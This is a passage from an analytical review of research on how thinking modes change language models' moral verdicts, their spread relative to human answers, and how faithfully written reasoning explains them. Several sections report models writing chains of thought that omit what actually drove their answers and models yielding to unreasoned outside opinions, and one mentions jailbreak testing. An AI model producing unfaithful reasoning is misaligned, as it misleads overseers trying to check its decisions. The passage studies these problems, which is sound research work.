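The amount of reasoning per call varied 80-fold between the models in Madur's study, and Gemini produced a little reasoning even with thinking nominally off. Madur describes every setting as the lightest the provider offers, but ran GPT-5.5 at "medium" when "low" was also available.

Ranking the models by how often thinking changed their verdicts doesn't separate differences between the models from differences in how much they reasoned. Qwen and DeepSeek reasoned most and changed the most verdicts. But GPT-5.5 changed six verdicts to Gemini's one while using about a sixth as many tokens. Claude may have changed only 1% of its verdicts because it barely reasoned.

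Huang's records of token use, which include the same Claude model, support that explanation. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of calls. When Huang allowed it about 8,000 tokens, it used a median of seven. Only the maximum setting produced substantial reasoning, with a median of 656 tokens. Claude Sonnet 5 skipped reasoning on 99.1% of low-effort calls, and GPT-5.6 Luna on 60.5%. In a study that reports only the setting, the model may have reasoned no more with thinking switched on than with it off.

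Token use also depends on the question. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), which uses dilemmas about moderating offensive posts, people took about 31% longer over the harder choices, and the six reasoning models used between 51% and 306% more tokens. An evaluator therefore can't measure the effect of reasoning by comparing verdicts that had longer and shorter reasoning, because the longer reasoning will mostly come from harder cases. The evaluator has to vary the amount of reasoning on the same questions.

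#### Several levels on the same questions

Huang's study does this, and the effect differs by provider. In each dilemma, one option accepts a harm or breaks a rule for the greater good, and a higher stance score favours that option. These are the average scores across the dilemmas:

| Model | No reasoning | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
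| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.11 | −0.02 | 0.08 |

All three OpenAI models leaned further towards the greater good as they reasoned more. The averages for the five Claude models moved by 0.04 at most. This pattern suggests that thinking can change what some models favour as well as how consistently they answer. It needs to be replicated, because the averages are based on 18 dilemmas and have no published uncertainty intervals.

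More reasoning effort also made answers more one-sided. For GPT-5.5, the share of answer probabilities near 0 or 1, where the model almost always gives the same answer, rose from 47% without reasoning to 67% at low effort and 69% at high effort. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it rose from 42% without reasoning to 75% at maximum effort. Repeated samples from a thinking model may therefore reveal less about how closely balanced a case is.

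Other tests with several reasoning budgets also found uneven effects. In *HarvestBench* (2026), models can accept a loss to avoid driving over animals. More reasoning reduced the number of animals a model killed only when the prompt contained a moral instruction. Even then, doubling the reasoning tokens often changed little until the total passed some threshold, and extra reasoning made no difference for Claude Opus 4.8. When Reblitz-Richardson gave OLMo-3 a larger reasoning budget, four decisions changed, but not all in the same direction.

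### Do the verdicts move closer to people's?

Few studies compare the same model with thinking on and off and also include human answers. The most useful is *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, by Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, which tested seven models in both modes. In its scenarios, two patients need the same kidney and differ only in that one smoked, drank heavily, used drugs or ate badly. The models rated from 1 to 5 how responsible that patient was for the illness and for not getting the kidney. The human answers come from an earlier experiment by Chan and colleagues.

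Thinking raised the models' responsibility ratings by an average of 0.36 for the illness and 0.56 for missing out on the kidney. This brought them closer to people's ratings, because models without thinking assigned less responsibility than people did. The thinking configurations averaged 3.91 for the illness and 3.55 for the kidney, and people averaged 3.94 and 3.56.

With thinking switched on, the models' decisions moved further from people's. When asked who should get the kidney, 67.6% of people chose the patient without the harmful habit. The models chose to decide at random in 81.5% of trials without thinking and 88.0% with it. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that reasoning widens the gap between judging someone responsible and acting on that judgement.

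Two models account for most of the change in decisions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's share of choices for the patient without the habit fell from 32.8% to 1.7%, and GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 58.9% to 46.1%. The other five chose that patient at most 5% of the time in either mode, so they could hardly move further from the human pattern. The test format had a larger effect than thinking did. When the researchers put each question in a separate conversation, random choices across all the models fell from 83% to 64%.

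The researchers don't claim that people are right to hold past habits against a patient. Their results show that one model can move towards human answers on one question about a case and away from them on the next, so a study that used only one of these questions could report either effect, depending on the question. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025), which compares 14 models with millions of public votes on trolley problems, similarly found that reasoning made models more decisive without reliably bringing them closer to the public. But its reasoning and default models don't always have the same weights, so some of the difference may come from their training.

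## When does reasoning make moral judgements worse?

Reasoning often makes a model more decisive, which can make its judgements worse on questions that divide people. If 60% of people find an act acceptable and the model answers "acceptable" almost every time after reasoning, it matches the majority but no longer shows that many people disagree. Reasoning can also lead a model to a worse verdict than its direct answer, for example when it bases an argument on a misleading hint in the prompt. There is some evidence for both harms, but the most careful studies of the first aren't about moral questions, and the main study of misleading hints seems to have a problem with its labels.

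### Measuring lost spread

Suppose 60% of people say the white lie about the haircut was acceptable and 40% say it wasn't. A model's direct answers split 55/45, and its answers after reasoning split 98/2. Majority agreement gives both the same score, because "acceptable" is the more common answer each time. To see the difference, an evaluator has to compare whole distributions. The simplest measure is total variation distance:

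$$D = \frac{1}{2} \sum_v |P(v) - Q(v)|$$

Here $P(v)$ is the share of people who give verdict $v$, and $Q(v)$ is the share of the model's answers that do. The result is the share of the model's answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. Another option is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$. The table adds a third model, which leans slightly the wrong way:

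| Model's "acceptable" share | Agrees with the majority? | Total variation distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Yes | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 98% | Yes | 0.38 | 0.904 |
| 45% | No | 0.15 | 0.045 |

The model at 45% fails on majority agreement but is much closer to the human split than the model at 98%. KL divergence penalizes near-certainty most heavily, and it becomes infinite if the model never gives a verdict that some people give. That can happen by chance when an evaluator estimates the model's distribution from 20 replies, so total variation distance is safer for small samples.

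Neither measure suits a rating scale, because both ignore the order of the ratings. If everyone answers 3, a model that always answers 4 has the same total variation distance as one that always answers 7. Earth mover's distance, the average number of scale points the model's answers would have to move to match people's, would be 1 for the first model and 4 for the second.

Whether lost spread is harmful depends on what the model is used for. A single reply from the 55/45 model matches a randomly chosen person 51% of the time, compared with 60% for the 98/2 model. Someone who wants the verdict most people share is better off with the 98/2 model. But that model is worse at representing a population, as in a simulated survey, and at finding posts that need a human moderator because people will disagree about them.

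### Does reasoning narrow a model's answers?

Wang and colleagues, who tested model judges with all four combinations of reasoning and readout, also measured the spread of each model's scores, rescaled from 1–9 to 0–1. When GPT-4o wrote a brief explanation before scoring a chatbot reply, the average standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039, or from about 0.8 of a point to 0.3 on the original scale. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.101 to 0.060. When GPT-4o had to choose between two replies, reasoning reduced the spread to almost nothing, from 0.065 to 0.002.

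These are judgements of text quality, not morality, and the researchers measured the spread after a single chain of thought. Different chains can lead to different verdicts, so averaging over many chains might remove some of the narrowing.

Huang's results suggest that some of the loss is real. The study gave models each moral dilemma many times, so it captured variation between reasoning chains, and answers still became more one-sided as reasoning effort rose. But it had no human answers for comparison, so we can't tell whether the models' answers became less like people's or only more consistent.

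### Predicting how people will split

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can predict disagreement between human annotators. The annotators had labelled posts for hate speech and emotion, and chatbot replies for helpfulness. Hate speech labels involve moral views to some extent, but none of the tasks required a moral verdict. The models predicted what share of annotators would choose a label, and the researchers compared this with the true share.

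One study compared ordinary chat models, with and without a chain of thought, to reasoning-trained models built on the same base models, at five sizes from 8 to 671 billion parameters. One test set was a random sample, and another contained only items on which between a third and a half of the annotators disagreed with the majority. On these contested items, the reasoning-trained models came closer than the ordinary ones to the split among annotators in only 18% of 50 comparisons. But adding a chain of thought to an ordinary model brought it closer to that split in 70% of comparisons.

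Averaging the published distances over the five contested datasets gives a more mixed picture:

| Model | No examples in the prompt | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no reasoning | 0.260 | 0.243 |
| Ordinary, chain of thought | 0.211 | 0.238 |
| Reasoning-trained | 0.246 | 0.264 |

Without examples, the reasoning-trained models did worse than ordinary models that used a chain of thought but slightly better than ordinary models that answered directly. With examples, they did worst of the three. On the random sample, where most items are less contested, they were slightly more accurate than the ordinary models. These results suggest that models trained with rewards for correct answers handle contested items poorly, but they don't support a general claim that reasoning destroys information about disagreement.

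All these distances are large. The true share on every contested item lies between one third and two thirds, so a program that always predicted 50% would have an average distance of at most 0.167. The comparison slightly favours that program, because the models weren't given the information that the items were contested, but recognising contested items is part of the task.

To find out why the reasoning-trained models did worse, the researchers read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason, and the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 made different predictions. In 85% of them, R1 concentrated on the annotation guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way, while V3 considered annotators' different backgrounds. When the researchers made the reasoning-trained models keep reasoning after they had finished, their predictions on contested items did not improve significantly.

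Ni and colleagues also used variance correlation, which correlates the variance of annotators' answers with the variance of the model's across items. If a share $p$ of annotators choose a label, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at an even split. A model can score well if its variance is higher on contested items, even if it underestimates how contested they are. For example, it could predict 90/10 for contested items and 99/1 for clear ones. A model that predicts 20/80 where people split 80/20 can also score well, because the variance is the same. An evaluator should therefore also report a distance between the model's distribution and the annotators'.

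### Moral dilemmas with a range of human answers

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested moral judgements directly in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. They used 1,618 dilemmas, with an average of 32 human judgements each, from the Reddit forum where users judge whether a poster was in the wrong. To reduce the risk that models would draw on memorised discussions, they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the posts and kept only those it no longer identified as coming from the forum. They then asked each model about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it, and compared the model's share of "acceptable" answers with people's.

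The shares from OpenAI's models differed from people's by an average of 0.25, and those from the Claude models by 0.28. The models did well where people agreed. Where people were almost evenly split, OpenAI's models were off by 0.34, often because they gave the same verdict, usually "acceptable", nearly every time.

The researchers sorted the dilemmas by the share of people on the majority side, from 50% to 100%, and found roughly equal numbers at each level. If the dilemmas are spread evenly over that range, a program that answered "acceptable" half the time on every dilemma would differ from people's judgements by about 0.25 on average, and so would one that always gave the majority verdict. On these averages, OpenAI's models were about as close to people as either program would be. Results for clear and contested cases should be reported separately, because an average over both can hide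 a model's success on the clear ones and its failure on the contested ones.

Two of OpenAI's reasoning-trained models, o1 and o3-mini, did about as well as GPT-4o-mini, so there is no sign here that reasoning training made the problem worse. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because the models differ in other ways and every reply included a written rationale.

Models' answers can also vary less than people's without reasoning being the cause. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Takemoto (2024) found that larger models agreed with the overall human preference in dilemmas about self-driving cars, but followed it almost every time, while people's answers were more graded. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that models can seem aligned with people in clear cases but diverge sharply in contested ones. Neither finding comes from a comparison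 of direct and reasoned answers.

The kidney experiment by Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce makes that comparison and provides the most direct evidence of harm. The gap between how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro and people chose the patient without the harmful habit rose from 0.35 to 0.66 when the model used thinking.

### Can evaluators recover the spread?

An evaluator who wants a distribution from a model that reasons should first average over many chains, which recovers whatever disagreement exists between them. A majority vote would hide that disagreement. Averaging can't help much if nearly all the chains reach the same verdict, and Huang's results suggest that this becomes more common as models reason more.

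Asking the model for a distribution has better support. Ni and colleagues compared asking the model directly what share of annotators chose a label with sampling ten answers. On contested items, the stated share was closer to the truth in 98.3% of comparisons. Some of this advantage comes from the wording of the sampling prompt, which asked for the most likely human label. If people were split 60/40, a model answering that prompt correctly would give the majority label all ten times, and its sampled distribution would be 100/0. The result shows that asking for a share works better than repeatedly asking for the majority label, but not that it works better than sampling the model's own verdicts.

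A stated share, such as "60% of people would accept the lie", is also a claim about people, and the model's own verdict may be that the lie is unacceptable. A researcher simulating a survey needs the claim about people, but one studying the model's own judgements still needs the verdict.

Combining several models is another option. Russo and colleagues spread the questions for each dilemma over a panel of models, which reduced the average distance from 0.25 to 0.22. On the most divided dilemmas, the distance was still about 0.3. A panel can only add disagreement that exists between its members, and in Madur's study five models from different companies agreed with one another about 90% of the time. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) similarly finds that leading models resemble each other in the moral grounds they select more than human annotators resemble each other, and that the models overlap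 much less with the annotators. If thinking mode brings models into closer agreement on disputed cases, as Madur's results tentatively suggest, a panel of thinking models would represent a divided public even less well.

Russo and colleagues also tried to vary the values behind each answer. The ten most common values in the models' explanations, such as autonomy and care, accounted for 81.6% of all mentions, compared with 35.2% for the ten most common in people's explanations. They recorded how often people mention each value in dilemmas on a given topic, randomly sampled sets of values according to those frequencies, and prompted the model to judge in light of a different set each time. They report that this improved alignment by 64.3%. Telling a model to answer as a person of a randomly chosen age and gender gave slightly worse results than asking OpenAI's models directly.

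The value method relies on a large collection of human explanations, and human data may matter more than any prompt. In Ni and colleagues' study, ModernBERT, a small model trained on thousands of human labels, had an average distance of 0.156 on the contested items, compared with 0.211 for the best setting in the table above. Where such data exist, training on them seems more reliable than choosing how much reasoning to use.

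### Does reasoning make a model yield to pressure?

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, studied what happens when a prompt includes someone else's opinion. They gave nine models 2,000 questions from the ETHICS dataset, each with two options, and then repeated them with a note in front. The note claimed that leading experts, or nearly everyone asked, had chosen a particular option, but gave no reasons. Half of the notes pointed to the option that the dataset labels correct and half to the other one. A third set of prompts also asked for one or two sentences of reasoning, and a fourth told the model to judge independently of outside opinion. These are the average results with the most strongly worded notes:

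| Prompt | Abandoned a correct answer after a misleading note | Corrected a wrong answer after a helpful note |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 37.1% | 36.8% |
| Brief reasoning first | 50.7% | 51.0% |
| Told to judge independently | 16.3% | 17.2% |

On factual questions, models followed helpful notes more often than misleading ones. On moral questions they followed both equally, a pattern the researchers call directional blindness. Reasoning made the models follow both kinds of note more often, but didn't make them better at telling the two apart. This happened even though the reasoning prompt included an instruction to ignore irrelevant social noise.

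Whether following more notes does harm depends on how often the notes are right. Suppose a model follows any contrary note with probability $y$, its first answer is right with probability $a$, and the note is right with probability $q$, independently of the model. The change in accuracy is then

$$y\,q(1-a) - y(1-q)a = y(q-a)$$

If a model is right 90% of the time and the notes it receives are right half the time, following 37% of the notes lowers its accuracy by about 15 percentage points, and following 51% lowers it by about 20. Following more notes would help if they were right more often than the model.

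#### Problems with the labels

Before seeing any note, the models matched the moral labels 50.3% of the time, no better than guessing. GPT-4o scored 48.6%. In *ProMoral-Bench*, comparable models scored between 92% and 96% with their best prompts on the everyday-morality part of the same dataset. Kim and Flanigan also used three other parts, which may be harder, but that is unlikely to explain why GPT-4o did no better than chance.

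One check tested whether the results held for questions on which at least seven of the nine models gave the same answer. From the counts in that check, the models appear to have matched the label on only about 51% of these questions, compared with 78% of the factual ones. Either the labels were matched to the wrong questions, or the models were mostly choosing a letter regardless of what it stood for.

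This undermines the claim about direction. If the labels have no relation to the models' answers, which notes count as helpful is arbitrary, and the two rates have to be about equal, however well the models judge. The researchers also analysed 500 chains of thought that ended in a misleading answer, and found that the note had affected the reasoning itself in 81.6% of the moral cases. That classification has the same problem, because it depends on which answer counts as correct.

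The finding that reasoning made models follow more notes doesn't depend on the labels, because checking whether a note changed an answer doesn't require them. But the finding is less general than the averages suggest. Kim and Flanigan state that models abandoned correct answers more often with reasoning in seven of nine cases, but their table shows an increase in six. The rate for Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, rose from 11.5% to 90.7%, while the average for the other eight rose only from 40.4% to 45.7%. A signed-rank test on the published figures for all nine models gives a p-value of about 0.10, but the paper reports 0.020.

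The results for GPT-4o are more worrying. With notes that cited experts, it abandoned correct answers 10% of the time when answering directly, 32% with one or two sentences of reasoning and 56% when it could reason at any length. If it gave its initial answers without reasoning, part of the increase could come from reasoning alone rather than from the notes' influence. A run with reasoning but no note would separate the two effects.

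The instruction to judge independently reduced misleading influence for every model, but it reduced helpful influence by almost the same amount. Making a model harder to influence is an improvement only if the model is more reliable than the people influencing it. Kim and Flanigan tested the instruction only with direct answers, so it is unclear whether it would also reduce misleading influence on a model that reasons before answering.

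### Biases that reasoning might or might not correct

Kim and Flanigan cite a study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), which found that language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decisions. One is omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful action more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. Another is a tendency to change decisions depending on how a yes–no question is worded. Finding these biases doesn't establish how reasoning affects them, but Huang tested this for the yes–no bias. Thinking substantially reduced the bias in several Claude models but made GPT-5.4-mini less consistent.

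In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short emotional passages before moral questions, some pleasant (such as a picnic) and some unpleasant (such as a foul smell). The unpleasant passages generally made models less likely to choose the action that follows a moral rule. In clear-cut cases, they lowered the average probability of that action by more than 30 percentage points for Llama 3.2 3B compared with no passage. But every kind of passage lowered the probability for that model, including pleasant ones, and the largest drop in any model compared with neutral passages was only a little over 10 points. Much of the 30-point drop therefore comes from adding text of any kind.

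Shaw and colleagues read those verdicts from token probabilities and limited replies to three tokens, so the models had no room to reason. In another test, on Reddit dilemmas, the models gave a short explanation with the verdict, and the effects were less consistent. The dilemmas were also much longer and the verdicts different, so this isn't evidence that reasoning helped. The main experiments show that irrelevant context can change a direct answer, but not whether a chain of thought would filter out that context or build on it, as with Kim and Flanigan's notes.

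### Harmful answers

According to ProMoral-Bench, Shaikh and colleagues (2022) found that step-by-step prompting made models more likely to produce toxic output when asked harmful questions. That result is now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since changed how they train models to reason and to refuse.

ProMoral-Bench tested newer models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. It counts both the harmful requests a model complies with and the harmless ones it refuses, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. Adding worked examples to prompts made models more resistant. But the benchmark varies prompts rather than reasoning training, so it can't show whether a model trained both to reason and to refuse still has the weakness found in 2022. A direct test would give the same model the same harmful requests with thinking on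 and off.

### Reasoning about both sides

If a chain of thought goes wrong by following one line of argument, an obvious remedy is to make the model consider the case for each verdict before it decides. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, provide evidence that models can produce more considerations than they normally use. They used MoReBench, a set of dilemmas for which philosophers listed the points a good analysis should cover. GPT-5.4 covered 68.2% of these points, weighted by importance, in an ordinary answer and 88.0% when asked to write such a list itself. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 70.9% to 89.0%.

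Zhu and Lazar conclude that sceptics have underestimated models' moral reasoning. But their measure may overstate that ability, since a list has more room for separate points than an essay, and even Llama 3.2 3B covered 81.2% this way. They also didn't test whether writing out the considerations first leads a model to a better verdict.

Ni and colleagues' results offer some indirect support. They instructed every model to consider why annotators might disagree, and with that instruction a chain of thought helped ordinary models predict how the annotators split. The reasoning-trained models received the same instruction, but their reasoning was mostly about the guidelines, so asking a model to consider other views may not be enough.

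Longer procedures of this kind, such as ProMoral-Bench's thought-experiment and self-correction prompts, lowered accuracy on questions with agreed answers. They might still help on contested questions, where the aim is to represent several views, but ProMoral-Bench wouldn't show this because it scores each answer against a single label.

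## What does the written reasoning tell an evaluator?

Evaluators need to check whether a model's written reasoning explains its verdict, because a model can write a good argument that had little to do with its answer. If they grade the reasoning as evidence of how well the model handles moral problems, they also need to check the grades, because a grader can mistake a long argument for a good one.

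### Testing whether reasoning explains the verdict

Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what produced the verdict. Evaluators have to test it by changing something and observing the effect. Reading the reasoning isn't enough, because an accurate account and a rationalisation may use the same words.

An evaluator can test the reasoning by adding a hint, asking about the haircut with and without a note that a philosophy professor finds the friend's answer unacceptable. If the note changes the verdict, faithful reasoning should mention it. Suppose 60 of 200 verdicts switch to "unacceptable" when the note is added, and the reasoning mentions the professor in 15 of those 60, or 25%. Some of these switches may be due to chance, and a second run without the note would show about how many. If 10 are due to chance, and the reasoning mentions the professor in none of those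 10, then the note changed about 50 verdicts and the reasoning mentioned it in about 30% of them.

In another test, the evaluator interferes with the reasoning. They can cut it off after each sentence and make the model answer immediately, or replace "the haircut could not be undone" with "she could still have had it fixed" and let the model continue. If the altered sentence changes the verdict, the text influences the answer. If the verdict is the same wherever the evaluator cuts, the later sentences probably made no difference, though on an easy question a model may reach the same answer with or without writing anything.

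Reasoning can pass this test and still fail the hint test. In the earlier example with three chains, the model argued from kindness half the time, from honesty 30% of the time and from both 20% of the time, and "permissible" had a probability of 0.63. Suppose the professor's note changes these shares to 20%, 70% and 10%. The probability of "permissible" falls to

$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.38$$

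Each chain affects the verdict exactly as it did before, so cutting or altering the text would show that the verdict depends on the reasoning. But no chain mentions the professor, whose opinion caused the change.

Written reasoning can improve a model's verdict without describing what caused it. While writing about a case, the model may mention a relevant norm or a person it would otherwise have overlooked, which makes a good verdict more likely. But the text can still omit other influences on the verdict, such as a hint or the order of the options. Higher accuracy after reasoning is therefore not evidence that the reasoning is faithful, though unfaithful reasoning may still be worth having if it improves the verdict.

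*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on how written reasoning can mislead. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that chains of thought can misrepresent what drove a model's prediction. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that two models trained to reason, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, routinely wrote reasoning that did not reflect how they reached their answers. Neither study was specifically about moral judgement, and newer models have since replaced the two that Chen and colleagues tested.

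### Reasons given before and after a choice

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared the reasons models give when they reason before choosing with those they give when they choose first and explain afterwards. They used 640 trolley problems in which a self-driving car can save only one of two groups, which varied in size, age, gender, social status and fitness. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight concern consequences, such as saving more lives, and eight concern duties, such as protecting the vulnerable or treating people equally.

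The researchers report the share of consequence-based reasons minus the share of duty-based ones. Converted into percentages, the consequence-based shares were:

| Dilemmas about | Reasons before the choice | Reasons after the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 68% | 79% |
| Gender | 43% | 50% |
| Social status | 48% | 55% |
| Fitness | 51% | 62% |
| All | 53% | 62% |

Samway and colleagues conclude that models tend to favour duties in their chains of thought and consequences in the explanations they give after choosing. The averages support the claim about explanations. In the chains of thought, though, the two kinds of reason were almost equally common on average, with consequences slightly ahead. Some individual models did lean towards duties there, including five of the six chat models that the researchers compared with reasoning-trained ones.

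The order also changed what the models chose. In cases where the groups differed in size, the models saved 79% of the possible extra lives when they reasoned first and 64% when they chose first. The reasons given before and after choosing are therefore often for different decisions. To find out whether the order changes how models explain the same decision, an evaluator would have to compare only cases where both orders led to the same choice.

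The way reasons are classified may partly explain why models gave fewer consequence-based reasons but saved more people. Treating every life as equal counts as a duty, but it is also a reason to save the larger group. Models that cited it more often also saved more people.

Across models, the reasons given before a choice predicted the choices better than the reasons given afterwards. Samway and colleagues take this as a sign that chains of thought are more faithful than later explanations, but acknowledge that they can't establish causes. Because their correlations compare different models, they show that models which often mention the number of lives also tend to save more lives, but not that mentioning it led to any particular choice.

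The lean towards duties also seems to depend on whether a model is trained or prompted to reason. In five of six pairs, the reasoning-trained model gave a larger share of consequence-based reasons than a similar chat model prompted to reason. The reasoning-trained model saved more people in all six pairs.

### Does principled language show principled reasoning?

Kasat and colleagues looked at how mature the reasoning sounds. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, first as a plain question, then with a request to reason step by step, and then with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. Language models assigned each answer to one of the six stages in Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. The lowest stages concern punishment and self-interest, the middle stages social approval and rules, and the highest stages rights and universal principles. Of more than 600 answers,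 86% fell into the two highest stages. The researchers put the human figure at about 20%.

They call this pattern "moral ventriloquism", meaning that models have learned the language of mature moral thought without the development behind it. As evidence, they report that a few models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage reasons for choices they assigned to stages 3 or 4. But Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and most choices fit several stages. In his best-known dilemma, a man can refuse to steal a drug for his dying wife because he fears prison or because he thinks everyone's property deserves respect. The mismatch may therefore come from assigning stages to choices rather than from the models.

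The comparison with people is also weak. One source for the human figures, the Moral Machine experiment, collected millions of choices about self-driving cars but no explanations to classify. The researchers acknowledge that their argument may be circular, because Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what developers train models to express. The models that did the grading have had similar training.

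The average stage was 5.20 for the plain question, 5.48 with step-by-step reasoning and 5.61 with the philosopher role. These differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.15), and Kasat and colleagues conclude that prompting has no real effect. However, a study of this size could easily miss a real effect, and the rise of 0.41 from the plain question to the philosopher role is large given that the averages for the 13 models ranged only from 5.00 to 6.00. The firmer result is that nearly every model produces reasoning about rights and principles, so an evaluator can't learn much about a particular model from its doing so.

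### How the reasons change along the way

In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An had GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B reason about 1,200 scenarios in four fixed steps. At each step, a scoring model divided 100 points among five ethical theories, including Kant's theory of duty, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The theory with the most points changed in 55.4% to 57.7% of transitions between consecutive steps, depending on the model, and stayed the same throughout only 16.4% to 17.8% of the reasoning chains.

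The researchers interpret the changes as organised deliberation. The changes aren't pure chance, since picking one of five theories at random each time would produce a change 80% of the time. But the leading theory typically received only about 35 of the 100 points, so a small difference in scoring could change which theory led. The prompt also shaped the pattern, as all three models moved towards utilitarianism at the third step, where the instruction was to evaluate the situation from several perspectives.

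A smaller experiment provides better evidence that mixing theories helps. Six OpenAI models judged 100 scenarios with or without structured steps, and with a free choice of theory or one prescribed theory. They were right 60.8% of the time with both the steps and a free choice, and 53.4% to 54.0% of the time in the other three conditions. But the results for a prescribed theory are averaged over all five theories, including ones that may suit a question badly, so they don't show that mixing theories is better than using one well-chosen theory.

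Huang, Kwak and An also report a "faithfulness" score of about 0.19. It measures how well the text justifies each change of theory, not whether the text produced the verdict. It is a doubtful measure even of justification, because human annotators found 94.4% of the changes they judged to be logically justified.

Reasoning text can still help predict whether a model will change its position when challenged. The researchers challenged 40 verdicts from the two open models with three kinds of persuasion. The models changed their position in 88.3% of trials where their reasoning had moved between theories, and in 68.3% where it hadn't. This result is promising but needs replication, because each group had only 20 reasoning chains.

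To connect the text to what happens inside a model, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama and Qwen. The classifiers could partly recover the mix of theories in each step. But a model may hold information that doesn't affect its verdict, so they also altered the activity that distinguished steady chains from changeable ones. Before the change, steady chains were slightly more accurate in both models. Afterwards, this advantage grew from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen and disappeared in Llama. Part of the difference may come from the compressed versions of the models they used for the altered runs.

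### Scoring the analysis against expert criteria

An evaluator can judge whether written reasoning analyses the case well, even if it doesn't explain the verdict. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) scores reasoning against criteria written by 53 experts in moral philosophy. The benchmark has 1,000 dilemmas and 23,018 criteria, with at least 20 for each dilemma. Some dilemmas come from people asking for advice, and others concern an AI system acting on its own. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental).

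A response that meets every positive criterion and no negative one should score 100, and the reverse should score 0. That corresponds to

$$s = 100 \times \frac{\sum_j |w_j|\, m_j}{\sum_j |w_j|}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $m_j$ is 1 if the response meets a positive criterion or avoids a negative one, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the haircut case had four criteria: consider the friends' trust (+3), note that the haircut can't be undone (+2), suggest an honest but kind reply (+1) and recommend mocking her (−2). A response that discusses trust and suggests a kind reply, but forgets that the haircut is permanent, scores 6 out of 8, or 75.

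An empty response would score 25 here because it avoids the negative criterion, and about 10 with the weights in the actual benchmark. This also makes one of the main results harder to interpret. On average, the models satisfied 81% of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those on explaining how different considerations bear on each other. A model can avoid harmful advice by giving no advice, but it has to write something to satisfy the criteria on explanation.

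The scores don't depend much on the verdict. Experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas, and the two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55. A language model, GPT-oss-120b, decides whether a response meets each criterion. The researchers chose it after comparing its decisions with those of human experts. Its F1 score was 76% in its weakest category, so individual decisions are often wrong even though the averages may be sound.

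#### Thinking text and length

Chiu and colleagues focus on the text that reasoning-trained models produce before they reply. For many commercial models, the provider releases only a summary of this text. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored just 27% on connecting considerations, possibly because the summary left out some of its reasoning.

The length of a response can also distort its score. In several model families, a smaller model scored higher than the largest one. The researchers suggest this is because smaller models spell out more of their reasoning, so they also report a corrected score, which multiplies the original by 1,000 and divides it by the average response length in characters. A score of 80 at 2,000 characters becomes 40, and a score of 30 at 500 characters becomes 60. This correction penalises long responses too heavily, because a response can't cover twice as many criteria every time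 its length doubles.

Scores for thinking text also do not reliably predict scores for the reply that a user reads. Across 14 models, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.21, or 0.47 after the length correction, and neither figure was statistically significant. An evaluator who wants to assess a model's advice should therefore score the reply itself.

### Asking models to write the criteria

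Zhu and Lazar argue that low scores on *MoReBench* come largely from how the benchmark asks for and recognises good reasoning. Part of their evidence is the comparison described earlier, between the criteria that models write on request and their ordinary answers. The full results, on 100 dilemmas, include four small models. These are the shares of the experts' criteria that each model covered:

| Model | Criteria the model wrote | Open answer |
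|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

This finding is about elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. It supports the claim that a model may be able to identify a consideration that it leaves out of an ordinary answer, so an omission doesn't prove to an evaluator that the model can't identify it. But someone who asks for advice gets the ordinary answer, and the model's ability to list further points helps only if that person asks for them.

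The three leading models scored 15 points higher than the four small ones in open answers but only 3 points higher in lists, where Llama 3.1 8B beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. If lists measured the ability to reason about a dilemma, they would probably separate these models more clearly.

A long list can achieve high coverage without weighing anything. If each item has probability $q$ of matching a given criterion, independently of the others, a list of $n$ items covers an average share of

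$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

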